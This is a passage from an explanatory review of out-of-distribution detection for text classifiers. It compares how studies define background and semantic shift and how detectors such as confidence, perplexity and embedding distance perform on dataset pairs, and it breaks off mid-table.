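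Vocabulary doesn't explain every difference in performance. The same program did slightly worse on reviews by people under 35 than on reviews by people over 45 (86.5% against 87.7%), even though the younger group's reviews contained slightly fewer unfamiliar words.

Plank proposes replacing separate domains with a "variety space", whose many dimensions include topic, genre, dialect and the writer's age. A dataset is a sample from one region of this space:

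$$\mathcal{D} \sim P(X, Y \mid V),$$

where $V$ stands for all these factors, many of them unknown. The formula makes both the texts $X$ and the labels $Y$ depend on $V$. A factor such as dialect can therefore change $P(Y \mid X)$ as well as $P(X)$. Ramponi and Plank include annotators' biases among the factors, so two datasets can be different varieties partly because different people labelled them.

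### Separating topic from genre

Topic and genre usually change together, so it is hard to tell which one causes a problem. In *What's in a Domain?*, van der Wees and colleagues separated them by collecting Arabic news articles and readers' comments on the same articles, so that both genres covered the same topics in similar amounts. The researchers trained a translation system on equal amounts of both genres and scored its English translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

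The system scored 19.9 on news and 16.0 on comments, a gap of 3.9 points. Scores across the five topics differed by only 0.6 points on average, so the researchers concluded that genre mattered much more than topic.

But combining the genres hides larger differences between topics, because they mostly cancel out. Politics had the highest score of any topic among the news articles (21.3) and the lowest among the comments (13.6). Among the comments, the gap between health and politics was 4.1 points, about as large as the overall gap between genres. The effect of topic seems to depend on genre, so a single average for each topic or genre can be misleading.

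Dialect may be part of the reason. A bilingual speaker examined the unfamiliar words in 500 sentences. In the political comments, a quarter of the unfamiliar words were dialect forms, typically the Egyptian future tense, because the collection included articles about elections in Egypt. None of the dialect forms came from the news articles. The difficulty with political comments could therefore be partly a difficulty with Egyptian Arabic. Spelling also accounted for 43% of the unfamiliar words in the comments, compared with 6% in news.

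### Dialect in toxicity labels

A translation system may translate an unfamiliar dialect badly. A toxicity classifier, which predicts whether an online comment is abusive, may label a friendly comment as abusive. For example, Australians can affectionately call a friend a "mad bastard", but a classifier trained on comments from places where "bastard" is nearly always an insult would probably label the comment toxic with high confidence.

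Adding comments in the dialect to the training data helps only if the labels are right. Suppose annotators who speak the dialect would mark 10% of these comments as toxic, the same share as for all other comments. Dialect is then independent of the label, as Arora and colleagues require of a background feature. If the platform hires annotators who don't know the dialect, they might mark 30% as toxic. Dialect would then predict the label and count as a label feature, even though the comments are the same.

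A classifier trained on the second set of labels would learn to associate the dialect with abuse, and a test with labels from the same annotators would count the resulting predictions as correct. An OOD detector wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the test comments come from the same distribution as the training comments. The platform would have to ask people who know the dialect to relabel some of the comments.

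The groups a comment mentions can also mislead a classifier. Arora and colleagues discuss CivilComments, a dataset that records whether each comment mentions any of eight groups, including women, Muslims and Black people. They cite a test in which a standard classifier's accuracy was 34.2% lower on the worst group of comments than on average. Such a classifier might flag a comment as toxic only because it names a group. Arora and colleagues suggest that a system could detect these comments and handle them differently, but warn that someone could use the same detector to discriminate against the people it picks out.

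Whether a comment mentions a group depends on its topic, whereas its dialect depends on who wrote it. A Muslim may write about football in standard English without mentioning Muslims, and a critic of Islam may mention them. A test on comments that mention Muslims therefore doesn't show how a classifier treats comments that Muslims write.

### When style is the label

For a detector of machine-written text, style is evidence for the label rather than background. In a film review, for example, the phrasing helps show whether a person or a language model wrote it, while the film and the reviewer's verdict are background. If a language model paraphrases a positive review written by a person, a sentiment classifier should still label it positive. But in one standard test of these detectors, every text that a language model has paraphrased counts as machine-written.

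Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, tested how well a detector of machine-written text works on a new background. They used MAGE, a collection of about 437,000 texts from ten sources, with machine-written texts from 27 language models. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on nine sources and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each source had been left out once. The set of language models stayed the same throughout.

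The table compares some of the results with those of a detector trained and tested on all ten sources. The last column gives the share of machine-written texts the detector caught when its threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts.

| Source left out of training | AUROC | Machine-written texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 80.1% |
| Arguments from a Reddit forum (cmv) | 98.7% | 86.6% |
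| Stories written from prompts (wp) | 97.1% | 55.2% |
| News articles (xsum) | 82.5% | 27.4% |
| Average over all ten | 93.4% | 58.8% |

The detector was badly overconfident about unfamiliar sources, despite an average AUROC of 93.4%. It gave 60.4% of the human-written texts a probability of at least 95% of being machine-written. AUROC can remain high because it depends only on the order of the scores. If human-written texts get 0.96 and machine-written ones get 0.99, the order is perfect, but a threshold of 0.5 flags both as machine-written.

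Shen and colleagues adapted a detector with twenty labelled texts from the new source, ten human-written and ten machine-written, and combined the adapted detector with the original. This raised the average share of machine-written texts caught from 58.8% to 69.0%.

Shen and colleagues say that their design isolates the effect of topic because the labels and the language models stay fixed. But their ten "topic domains" are existing datasets, which also differ in genre, register and length. Leaving out the news articles, for example, removes a genre as well as a set of topics. The results therefore measure the effect of a new source. Separating out the part of that effect due to topic would require an experiment like that of van der Wees and colleagues.

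They also compared the effects of new sources and new language models, using a classifier trained on student theses and paper abstracts to recognise human-written, machine-written and mixed texts. It correctly labelled 93.7% of texts similar to its training data, and 92.7% when the machine-written text came from language models not used in training. Its accuracy fell to 72.7% on essays for IELTS, an English-language test.

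A new language model probably writes somewhat differently, which changes the label features, yet changing the model had almost no effect. Changing from theses to essays caused a much bigger drop, although it is nominally a background shift. The essays may have changed the label features too, because most people who take IELTS are not native speakers of English and may write differently from the people in the training data. The experiment can't separate the effect of a new genre from that of a new group of writers.

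### Sentiment as a style

Style-transfer research, which tries to rewrite a text in another style while keeping its content, also treats style as the label. Arora and colleagues compare their division of features to one used in this field, citing *Style Transfer in Text* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2017). They match content with label features and style with background features.

This match doesn't fit one of the two tasks in that paper. Fu and colleagues turned research paper titles into news headlines, and positive reviews into negative ones, each in both directions. They list "positive" and "negative" as style types, just like "paper" and "news", but in sentiment classification, "positive" and "negative" are the labels.

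Their method makes the conflict exact. An encoder, which is a neural network that converts a sentence into numbers, produces a content representation $c$. A second network tries to guess the style $l$ from $c$, while training pushes the encoder to make the guess as uncertain as possible. A decoder then has to reconstruct the sentence, and in one version it receives $c$ together with a separate representation of the style. There are 400,000 positive and 400,000 negative sentences, so if the encoder succeeds completely, then

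$$p(l \mid c) = \tfrac{1}{2} = p(l), \quad \text{and by Bayes' rule} \quad p(c \mid l) = p(c).$$

The last equation is the condition that Arora and colleagues set for background features, with the content representation in place of $\phi_b(x)$ and sentiment as the label. In the review task, content is therefore the background and style contains the label features, whereas Arora and colleagues treat style as background and content as the source of label features. Their pairing does work for the titles if the task is to classify them by research topic, because whether a title comes from a paper or a newspaper is then background.

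According to *Text Style Transfer* (2020), a survey, style transfer researchers define style by the labels in their datasets, and sentiment and formality are two of the most popular benchmarks. The survey acknowledges that sentiment may not be a style, because changing it arguably changes what the sentence means. Another survey, *Text Style Transfer* (2024), describes methods that assume each token carries either style or content, but not both. Arora and colleagues similarly assume that label features and background features are separate. A word like "slapped" in the slang tweet violates both assumptions.

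*From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) suggests a stricter rule, under which an attribute shouldn't be a goal of style transfer if it can't be changed without losing content. Sentiment would be excluded, since "the soup was delicious" and "the soup was disgusting" make incompatible claims. Style would then be much closer to what Arora and colleagues mean by background, but the field would lose one of its main benchmarks.

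### What a dataset description needs to state

The same label, "background shift", covers very different pairs of datasets. Arora and colleagues apply it to all three of these:

| ID and OOD data | Subject | Genre and form | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB and Yelp | Films, then businesses | User reviews in both | Star ratings by the reviewers in both |
| IMDB and SST-2 | Films in both | Full user reviews, then single sentences from critics' reviews | Star ratings by the reviewers, then judgements by readers |
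| SNLI and RTE | Everyday scenes, then mostly news | Photo captions, then sentences from articles | Three classes, then two |

IMDB and Yelp differ mainly in subject. IMDB and SST-2 share a subject but differ in almost everything else, including who decides whether a text is positive. If a critic writes a scathing sentence in a favourable review, a reader who sees only that sentence would mark it negative, but a star rating for the whole review would be positive.

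RTE combines two of SNLI's three classes, "contradiction" and "neither", into one. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that this changes the label information somewhat, but they consider the change of domain more prominent.

Ramponi and Plank recommend that researchers document what they know about how their datasets vary. For a background shift, this means stating the task, the label set and how common each label is. The description should also explain who assigned the labels, what they saw and whether they knew the dialect. It should give the subject, genre, register, writers and typical text length for both datasets, so that readers can tell which of these changed.

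Researchers also need evidence that people express the labels in the same way in both datasets. They could have annotators label a sample of the new texts under the original instructions, then look for expressions whose label has changed, such as "cold" when the reviews change from soup to beer.

"Yelp reviews, a different domain" gives little information about how these texts differ from the film reviews or what the two sets share. A more useful description is "restaurant reviews by users of the same website, similar in length to the film reviews, with labels from the same star ratings". If a detector flags these texts, their subject is a likely reason, unlike slang, length or a new labelling rule.

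## How the definition changes which detectors succeed

Researchers have compared confidence, perplexity and embedding distance on many pairs of text datasets. No detector does best on every pair, and which one appears best on "semantic shift" or "background shift" depends on which pairs the researchers classify as each. The best-known comparisons date from 2021 to 2023 and use RoBERTa and GPT-2, which are very small by current standards, so a detector built on a newer model might do much better or fail in other ways.

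### Confidence and perplexity on 14 pairs

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, by Arora and colleagues, compares classifier confidence with perplexity on 14 pairs of datasets. The RoBERTa classifier (110 million weights) and the GPT-2 language model (117 million) are about the same size.

They treated the class splits of HuffPost and DBPedia as semantic shifts and the other twelve pairs as background shifts. Six of the twelve paired the review collections IMDB, SST-2 and Yelp with one another, and the other six did the same with the sentence-pair collections SNLI, RTE and MNLI. MNLI has the same three labels as SNLI but takes its sentences from several genres. The table shows some of the results as AUROC (%).

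| ID data | OOD data | Type of shift | Perplexity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost, five largest categories | HuffPost, other categories | Semantic | 60.2 | 78.9 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | Background | 98.7 | 57.5 |
| IMDB | Yelp | Background | 77.9 | 67.1 |
| Yelp | IMDB | Background | 86.6 | 61.8 |
| SNLI | MNLI | Background | 96.7 | 75.6 |
| MNLI | SNLI | Background | 75.7 | 56.1 |
| MNLI | RTE | Background | 68.0 | 76.5 |

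Confidence did better on both semantic-shift pairs, and perplexity did better on eleven of the twelve background-shift pairs. Over those twelve, perplexity averaged 88% and confidence 67%. These results broadly fit the theory that a classifier's confidence depends mainly on label features.

The background pairs vary in difficulty, though. Perplexity scored at least 96.9% on all four pairs that included SST-2, but only 77.9% and 86.6% on the two that combined IMDB and Yelp. It therefore detected the change between SST-2's single sentences and full reviews much more easily than the change between film reviews and business reviews.

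The exception was the move from MNLI to RTE, where confidence did better than perplexity. This is likely because MNLI covers several genres, so a language model fine-tuned on it assigns low perplexity to many kinds of sentence. Consistent with this explanation, perplexity did far better when the ID data were SNLI's photo captions than when they were MNLI's mix of genres.

Arora and colleagues also varied the size of each kind of shift. For background shift, they added unrelated text to SST-2 sentences, using Wikipedia for ID texts and online comments for OOD texts. As they increased the added text from 25 to 200 words, perplexity became better at detecting OOD texts, while the performance of confidence changed less. For semantic shift, they started with the 40 largest HuffPost categories as ID and moved them to the OOD side ten at a time. Detection then improved more with confidence than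 with perplexity. But having fewer ID categories also makes classification easier, which may explain part of the improvement.

When IMDB was the ID data, a larger RoBERTa with 355 million weights was much better than the smaller model at detecting Yelp reviews from its confidence. On the HuffPost categories, the two models did about equally well. Arora and colleagues suggest that the larger classifier retained some background features. If so, confidence can sometimes reflect the background, and the advantage of perplexity might shrink as classifiers grow.

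### Edited reviews and sentences made from templates

The pattern did not hold on eight challenge sets, which researchers build to expose a particular weakness in a model. The in-distribution data were IMDB for the edited reviews and MNLI for the other sets.

| OOD data | Type of shift | Perplexity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews edited to reverse the verdict | Semantic | 53.5 | 63.7 |
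| Antonym: sentence pairs that differ by a word and its opposite | Semantic | 4.5 | 55.3 |
| Numerical reasoning: sentence pairs about quantities | Semantic | 27.5 | 75.8 |
| HANS: sentence pairs made from templates, with high word overlap | Background | 98.3 | 55.0 |
| "And false is not true" added to the second sentence | Background | 44.5 | 60.5 |
| "And true is true" added to the second sentence | Background | 42.4 | 61.7 |
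| "And true is true" added five times to the first sentence | Background | 19.6 | 51.6 |
| A misspelt word in the first sentence | Background | 43.9 | 57.7 |

Perplexity should have been the best detector on all five background tests, but it was best only on HANS. Confidence was best on the other seven tests in the table, though its scores were often little better than chance.

In the antonym test, perplexity almost always ranked the OOD text as more familiar. A pair might consist of "The soup was hot" and "The soup was cold". The second sentence repeats most of the first, so a language model predicts it easily. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC from 4.5% to 95.5% but lower the AUROC on HANS from 98.3% to 1.7%. Developers who don't know which texts will arrive can't choose the right direction in advance. Arora and colleagues warn that an attacker could use repetition to make a text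 look familiar.

Confidence had a different weakness, because a classifier trained on MNLI can be confident and wrong on HANS. It learns from MNLI that sentences with many words in common tend to entail each other, but HANS contains pairs that share many words without entailment.

The definition also changes how many challenge sets count as each type of shift. Arora and colleagues class the edited reviews and the antonym and numerical tests as semantic shifts, but none of these introduces a new class, so all eight challenge sets are non-semantic under the label-set rule.

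Adding the challenge sets to the original 14 pairs gives 22 tests. Under Arora and colleagues' classification, perplexity does better on 12 of the 17 background tests, and confidence does better on all five semantic tests. Under the label-set rule, only two tests are semantic, and perplexity does better on 12 of the 20 non-semantic tests, which makes the case for choosing it much weaker.

### Embeddings before and after fine-tuning

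Chen and colleagues added embedding distance to the comparison. To test background shift, they paired IMDB with SST-2, and a Twitter collection for detecting toxic comments with a similar one from Wikipedia, and ran each pair in both directions. To test semantic shift, they held out classes from two news collections and two collections of requests to digital assistants. The table gives the average AUROC (%).

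| Detector | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 65.5 | 77.8 |
| Perplexity | 74.3 | 61.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance, pre-trained | 93.3 | 74.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance, fine-tuned | 72.3 | 88.5 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, pre-trained | 92.7 | 78.7 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance, fine-tuned | 72.6 | 89.5 |

Both distances detected background shift better with the pre-trained RoBERTa and semantic shift better with the fine-tuned one. The choice of embeddings mattered much more than the choice of distance.

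The averages hide large differences within each type of shift. With pre-trained embeddings, Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 below 2% on both pairs of film reviews. The rate rose to 44% when tweets were ID and Wikipedia comments were OOD, and to 74% in the other direction. Perplexity, which had been the best detector on nearly all of Arora and colleagues' background pairs, had an FPR95 of about 95% on both toxicity pairs, no better than guessing. Under semantic shift, Mahalanobis distance after fine-tuning accepted 1% and 12% of the unfamiliar requests in the two assistant collections, but 58% and 64% of the unfamiliar news.

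To find out why fine-tuning makes background shift harder to detect, Chen and colleagues tested what information the embeddings contained. At several points while fine-tuning RoBERTa on SST-2, they trained small classifiers, called probes, on its embeddings. The probes predicted two properties that have little to do with sentiment: a sentence's length and whether two neighbouring words had swapped places.

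As fine-tuning continued, RoBERTa became more accurate on sentiment, but both probes became less accurate, and the detector became worse at recognising IMDB reviews as OOD. The loss of length information matters especially because IMDB reviews are about twelve times as long as SST-2 sentences, which makes length the easiest way to tell the two collections apart.

This is only a correlation, so Chen and colleagues also tried training methods meant to preserve the pre-trained features. The most effective was to train the output layer alone before fine-tuning the whole model. This improved detection of background shift, reducing the average FPR95 from 81% to 60%, though that was still twice the 30% of the pre-trained model without fine-tuning. It also worsened detection of semantic shift, raising FPR95 from 34% to 42%. Their explanation predicts both effects of preserving the original features.

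Results also depend on how researchers extract the embedding, and this choice explains much of the pre-trained model's apparent weakness on new classes. The main tests used the embedding of a marker that RoBERTa places at the start of every text. When Chen and colleagues instead averaged the embeddings of all tokens in the first and last layers, the pre-trained model's FPR95 fell from 71% to 48% on semantic shift but rose from 30% to 36% on background shift.

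Before fine-tuning, a RoBERTa model three times as large did worse on background shift, with an FPR95 of 59%, about twice that of the smaller model. Arora and colleagues had found that the larger model did better on background shift, but they measured the confidence of a fine-tuned classifier.

### Combining the two distances

Since developers usually don't know which kind of shift to expect, Chen and colleagues combined the two Mahalanobis distances into a score called GNOME. Write $M_{\text{pre}}(x)$ for a text's distance from the training data in the pre-trained model and $M_{\text{ft}}(x)$ for its distance in the fine-tuned one. The score is

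$$S_{\text{GNOME}}(x) = -\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{M_{\text{pre}}(x) - \mu_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\text{pre}}} + \frac{M_{\text{ft}}(x) - \mu_{\text{ft}}}{\sigma_{\text{ft}}}\right],$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each distance on ID texts set aside for this purpose. Dividing by the standard deviation puts the distances on a common scale, so that the model with larger numbers doesn't dominate.

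Suppose a book review lies four standard deviations beyond the average film review in the pre-trained model, but at the average in the fine-tuned one. Averaging the two models' scores gives it −2. A text with a new label might have the opposite pattern and get the same score. A detector that used only one of the models would miss one of these texts. However, averaging also halves the score of a text that stands out in only one model, so a text 1.5 standard deviations out gets just −0.75.

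| Detector | FPR95, background shift | FPR95, semantic shift | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, pre-trained | 29.9% | 70.7% | 50.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance, fine-tuned | 81.0% | 33.9% | 57.4% |
| GNOME | 36.9% | 36.1% | 36.5% |

GNOME is slightly worse than the better single distance on each kind of shift, but far better than either distance when averaged over both kinds. Running more than one model doesn't by itself explain the gain, because adding up the distances from five fine-tuned models gave an average FPR95 of 55%.

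The average weights the two kinds of shift equally, but a real website's OOD texts may not be evenly split between them. By a rough calculation from the table, the pre-trained distance alone would accept fewer OOD texts than GNOME if more than about 83% of them were background shifts. The fine-tuned distance alone would accept fewer than GNOME if more than about 95% were semantic shifts. Between those proportions, GNOME would accept the fewest.

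GNOME also did well on cross-task pairs, in which the ID and OOD datasets come from different tasks. With SST-2 as the ID data and five datasets from other tasks as OOD, its average FPR95 was 26%, compared with 36% for the pre-trained distance and 49% for the fine-tuned one.

### One pair of datasets under three names

Researchers disagree most about what to call cross-task dataset pairs. One example combines 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussion group messages classified by topic, with RTE, a collection of sentence pairs. Every OOD text has a new kind of label, but its source, form and subject matter also differ.

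Arora and colleagues use the term task shift for pairs of datasets built for different tasks. They exclude these pairs from their study because people usually know what a system is for and rarely give it input meant for another task. Chen and colleagues call such pairs cross-task and treat them as a mixture of semantic and background shift. Uppaal and colleagues classify the move from 20 Newsgroups to RTE as a semantic shift.

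They tested Mahalanobis distance on this pair, on a background shift, and on HuffPost articles divided into ID and OOD categories. They list the HuffPost test, a same-domain class split, separately from semantic shift, although the label-set rule would make it a standard example of semantic shift. The table gives FPR95 for the pre-trained RoBERTa before and after ordinary fine-tuning.

| ID and OOD data | Names for the shift | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned |
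|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB and SST-2 | Background | 0.4% | 61.8% |
| 20 Newsgroups and RTE | Task, cross-task or semantic | 0.0% | 28.5% |
| HuffPost categories | Semantic or same-domain | 93.9% | 46.7% |

The best of the fine-tuning methods they tried reduced the 28.5% to 24.8%, still far behind the pre-trained model.

Because the pre-trained model groups texts by domain, its embeddings of RTE lay far from those of 20 Newsgroups, while those of the HuffPost categories overlapped. On average, unfamiliar HuffPost articles were only 0.1 degrees further from the nearest class centre than familiar ones. One pass of fine-tuning increased the difference to 12 degrees. With the pre-trained embeddings, nearest-neighbour distance worked better than Mahalanobis distance on the overlapping HuffPost categories, with an AUROC of 82% compared with 55%.

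They paired 20 Newsgroups with seven other datasets and called all seven pairs semantic shift. Their results can support opposite conclusions about semantic shift, depending on which pairs are averaged. The next table shows the average FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance for different sets of pairs.

| Tests that count as semantic shift | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned | Better detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups with seven other datasets | 0.2% | 19.2% | Pre-trained |
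| Those seven pairs and the HuffPost split | 11.9% | 22.6% | Pre-trained |
| HuffPost split only | 93.9% | 46.7% | Fine-tuned |

The same models, texts and scores can lead to opposite conclusions about fine-tuning, depending on how semantic shift is defined. Someone who follows Uppaal and colleagues' labels would conclude that fine-tuning harms the detection of semantic shift, while someone who excludes new tasks, as Arora and colleagues do, would conclude that it helps a great deal.

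Even the seven pairs don't all fit one definition. One combines 20 Newsgroups with HuffPost, which both cover politics. A newsgroup message and a HuffPost article about an election could reasonably have the same topic label, so under the label-set rule this pair is not a pure semantic shift.

Chen and colleagues also paired 20 Newsgroups with RTE and four other datasets. The pre-trained distance accepted almost none of the OOD texts, while the fine-tuned one accepted 16%. They concluded that non-semantic shift dominates in these pairs. Uppaal and colleagues got a similar result but presented it as success on semantic shift.

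Chen and colleagues' inference is also circular if they use it to classify the pairs. They found that pre-trained embeddings are better at detecting background shift, and then took the embeddings' success as a sign of background shift. A pair classified this way can't be further evidence for the original finding.

Confusion over the definition also affects claims about how common semantic shift is in practice. *BARLE* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2022) cites Arora and colleagues as saying that semantic shift is rare in real use. But Arora and colleagues described semantic shifts as common. They said that input meant for another task is rare, and they excluded such input from semantic shift.

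### Why background shift looked especially hard

In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran and colleagues (2023) later compared eight detectors that developers can add to a finished classifier, and concluded that background shift is particularly challenging. They used a fine-tuned RoBERTa as the classifier. For semantic shift, they trained it on one of three subject areas in 20 Newsgroups (computers, politics or sports) and used the other two as OOD. For background shift, they used every pairing of IMDB, SST-2 and Yelp.

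The table gives the average AUROC (%) of five of the detectors. The last column comes from a separate test, with RoBERTa trained on seven large HuffPost categories and ten others treated as OOD.

| Detector | Semantic shift, 20 Newsgroups | Background shift, reviews | New HuffPost categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 93 | 82 | 74 |
| Energy | 96 | 81 | 78 |
| GradNorm | 95 | 72 | 77 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 97 | 92 | 80 |
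| ViM | 98 | 91 | 80 |

Energy uses the sizes of all the classifier's logits instead of only its highest probability. GradNorm measures gradients, which indicate how training would change the output layer's weights. ViM combines the logits with information from the embedding.

Confidence, energy and GradNorm lost 11 to 23 points when the test changed from semantic to background shift. All three depend on the output layer, which developers train to separate labels, so it is unlikely to respond much to a new background. Nearest-neighbour distance and ViM use the embedding, and they lost only four to seven points. These smaller losses are consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning removes some background information from the embedding, though some evidently remains.

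The other reason for the gap is that the semantic test was easy. Computers, politics and sports have very different vocabularies, and messages in the three areas average between 219 and 407 words, which gives a detector plenty of evidence. The HuffPost headlines average ten words and cover more similar subjects. Every detector in the table except GradNorm did worse on new HuffPost categories than on the background shifts. If Baran and colleagues had used HuffPost as their semantic test, they would probably have concluded that semantic shift was harder to detect.

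Even two tests of the same pair can give different results. With SST-2 as ID and Yelp as OOD, confidence had an AUROC of 57.5% in Arora and colleagues' study and 75.7% in Baran and colleagues'. This 18-point difference is large enough to change which detector looks best. Both studies used the same size of RoBERTa, but Arora and colleagues fine-tuned it for three passes through the data, while Baran and colleagues allowed up to 100 and stopped when results no longer improved.

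Baran and colleagues also made nonsense texts by drawing random words from the articles in each HuffPost category. Detectors found nonsense from the unfamiliar categories fairly easily, with an AUROC of 89% for nearest-neighbour distance. On nonsense from the familiar categories, nearest-neighbour distance scored only 68% and the confidence-based detector scored 59%. The classifier seems to have relied mostly on which words were present. Chen and colleagues had similarly found, using a probe, that fine-tuning weakens information about word order.

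This nonsense could count as a background shift, because someone could still guess "Travel" from a jumble of words about hotels and flights, in which case only the grammar has changed. But a reader who thinks a meaningless text has no topic would call it a semantic shift.

### Training a detector on one definition

Fine-tuning can preserve background information. Duan and colleagues define background shift as data from a new distribution whose classes are all familiar, and built a training method around that definition. They point out that an earlier method, contrastive learning, trains a model to represent texts with the same label similarly and texts with different labels differently. This training does not encourage the model to separate a film review from a restaurant review if both are positive.

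Their method, BARLE, creates artificial OOD texts from the training data. It hides a random word, uses a language model to predict likely replacements, picks one of them, and repeats this until it has replaced a set share of the words. In one of their examples, "a sane and breathtakingly creative film" became "a massive and perfectly executed painting", which changed the subject but kept the praise.

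The classifier then learns from three quantities at once:

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \alpha L_{\text{class}} + \beta L_{\text{background}}.$$

The first term penalises wrong labels, the second groups the real texts by label, and the third separates real texts from artificial ones. Developers choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ using only ID data. Duan and colleagues report that this improved detection of background shift in reviews and news without reducing accuracy on ID texts.

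The method depends on the artificial texts keeping their labels, but replacing random words doesn't guarantee this. Another of their examples changes "without having much dramatic impact" to "without having real economic implications". The original is a criticism, but the new version could come from a neutral news report. By their own definition, a text that no longer expresses the original opinion is not a background shift. However, they found that the replacements generally preserved the label, so such cases may be uncommon.

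### Close and distant classes in newer tests

Researchers who want to study new classes alone now often take the ID and OOD data from the same dataset. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) justifies this for images by explaining that two datasets may differ in style as well as classes, and that detectors respond more strongly to the style. It proposes a harder test that uses WordNet, a database of related word meanings, to divide closely related classes between ID and OOD.

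Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Text Meets Topology* for texts in networks, such as research papers linked by citations. They asked Claude, a language model from Anthropic, to choose which topics to hold out. In one version, the held-out topics resembled some of the remaining ones, and in the other they were as different from them as possible. The table gives the AUROC (%) for two collections of papers.

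| Detector | Cora, distant topics | Cora, close topics | Citeseer, distant topics | Citeseer, close topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 86.8 | 78.4 | 79.9 | 78.9 |
| Energy | 83.7 | 80.4 | 76.3 | 73.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 36.7 | 47.6 | 36.0 | 27.0 |
| Wang and colleagues' detector | 91.6 | 83.7 | 75.2 | 83.3 |

On Cora, close topics were harder for every detector except Mahalanobis distance, which did worse than guessing throughout. On Citeseer, the confidence-based detector's performance barely changed, and Wang and colleagues' own detector did eight points better on close topics.

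Holding out different topics also changes the classifier's task, which may partly explain the result. On Citeseer, the classifier labelled 87% of familiar papers correctly when the held-out topics were close but only 78% when they were distant, so the remaining topics were harder to tell apart in the "distant" version. Each version used only one choice of topics, so the result depends heavily on which topics Claude picked.

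The detectors also used the citation links, so these results may not carry over to plain text. Although the study is recent, its text embeddings came from MiniLM, which is small by recent standards, with only 23 million weights.

Wang and colleagues also compared their detector with two general language models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave each model a list of the familiar topics and let it answer that a paper belonged to none of them. On Cora, GPT-4o mini accepted 35% of the papers on unfamiliar topics and Gemini accepted 29%. When the researchers set their detector to accept the same share of familiar papers as GPT-4o mini, it accepted 25% of the unfamiliar ones, and when they matched it to Gemini, it accepted 17%. Much stronger language models have appeared since.

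Another of their tests replaced words in the papers with synonyms or antonyms and added some typing errors. The detectors detected both versions about equally well. On Citeseer, confidence had an AUROC of 96% for synonyms and 95% for antonyms. The typing errors may have made both versions easy to recognise. Both kinds of replacement are also mostly background shifts here, even though antonyms change the meaning of a sentence, because the classifier predicts a paper's topic. Changing "efficient" to "inefficient" does not turn a paper about databases into one about robotics.

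### Larger embedding models

*Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, describes a shift in detectors from models such as RoBERTa to larger, text-generating models such as LLaMA, which researchers fine-tune by training a small number of additional weights. It reports that these models, with scores designed for them, improve OOD detection considerably.

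Two benchmarks from 2025 test detectors on embeddings from these larger models. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) compares older embeddings with those from LLaMA, Mistral and OpenAI on news, social media posts and scientific publications. *TAD-Bench* (2025) covers spam, fake news and offensive language. It found large differences between detectors that used the same kinds of embedding, and nearest-neighbour methods were among the most reliable with their default settings. Baran and colleagues had also found that nearest-neighbour distance performed well, so their result seems to extend beyond RoBERTa.

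These benchmarks do not establish whether fine-tuning still helps with one kind of shift and hurts with the other. A spam message differs from an ordinary one in category, but usually also in source and style, so a detector that finds spam could be responding to any of these differences.

A larger model also doesn't remove the problem of summarising a text as a single embedding. *AP-OOD* (2026) shows that Mahalanobis distance can fail when a detector averages all the token embeddings. Suppose every familiar text has two tokens, with embeddings $(2, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$, and an unfamiliar text has tokens at $(0, 2)$ and $(0, -2)$. Both kinds of text average to $(0, 0)$, so any distance calculated from the average is the same for both. A detector that used the individual token embeddings could tell them apart.

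## Whether a background shift should trigger abstention

Abstaining on every unfamiliar text gives up some answers the classifier would have got right. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the developers want the detector to find.

### Three aims for a detector

A detector can serve at least three aims:

- New-class detection looks for texts that have no correct label in the label set.
- Failure detection looks for texts that the classifier will label wrongly.
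- Shift detection looks for texts from any source other than the training distribution.

*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) distinguishes new-class detection from failure detection. New-class detection helps developers collect examples of new categories and extend the classifier. Failure detection is meant to prevent mistakes when the classifier is in use.

Write $y$ for the correct label of a text and $f(x)$ for the label the classifier gives it. The detector should then flag the text if

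$$\text{new class: } y \notin \mathcal{Y}_{\text{train}}, \qquad \text{failure: } f(x) \neq y.$$

The classifier can only choose labels from its set, so it always mislabels a text from a new class. Failure detection therefore covers every text that new-class detection does, plus the texts from known classes that the classifier mislabels. Shift detection depends on neither the true label $y$ nor the prediction $f(x)$.

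Suppose the film classifier labels the slang tweet negative because it interprets "slapped" literally, but labels the book review and the edited review correctly. The table shows what an ideal detector would do under each aim. The last row adds an ordinary review from the film website that the classifier mislabels because the review is sarcastic.

| Text | New-class detection | Failure detection | Shift detection |
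|---|---|---|---|
| A: book review | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| B: slang tweet about a film | Accept | Flag | Flag |
| C: refund request | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| D: film review with its verdict reversed | Accept | Accept | Flag |
| E: neutral film review | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Sarcastic review from the film website | Accept | Flag | Accept |

The three aims lead to the same decision only for the refund request and the neutral review. The right decision on the tweet can also depend on the classifier. If the developers switch to one that understands slang, a failure detector should accept the tweet.

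### Accuracy under background shift

In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues also measured the accuracy of their RoBERTa classifiers on the twelve background shifts. Accuracy fell on nine and rose on three. The table shows half of the results as percentages.

| Training data | New data | Accuracy on familiar texts | Accuracy on new texts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
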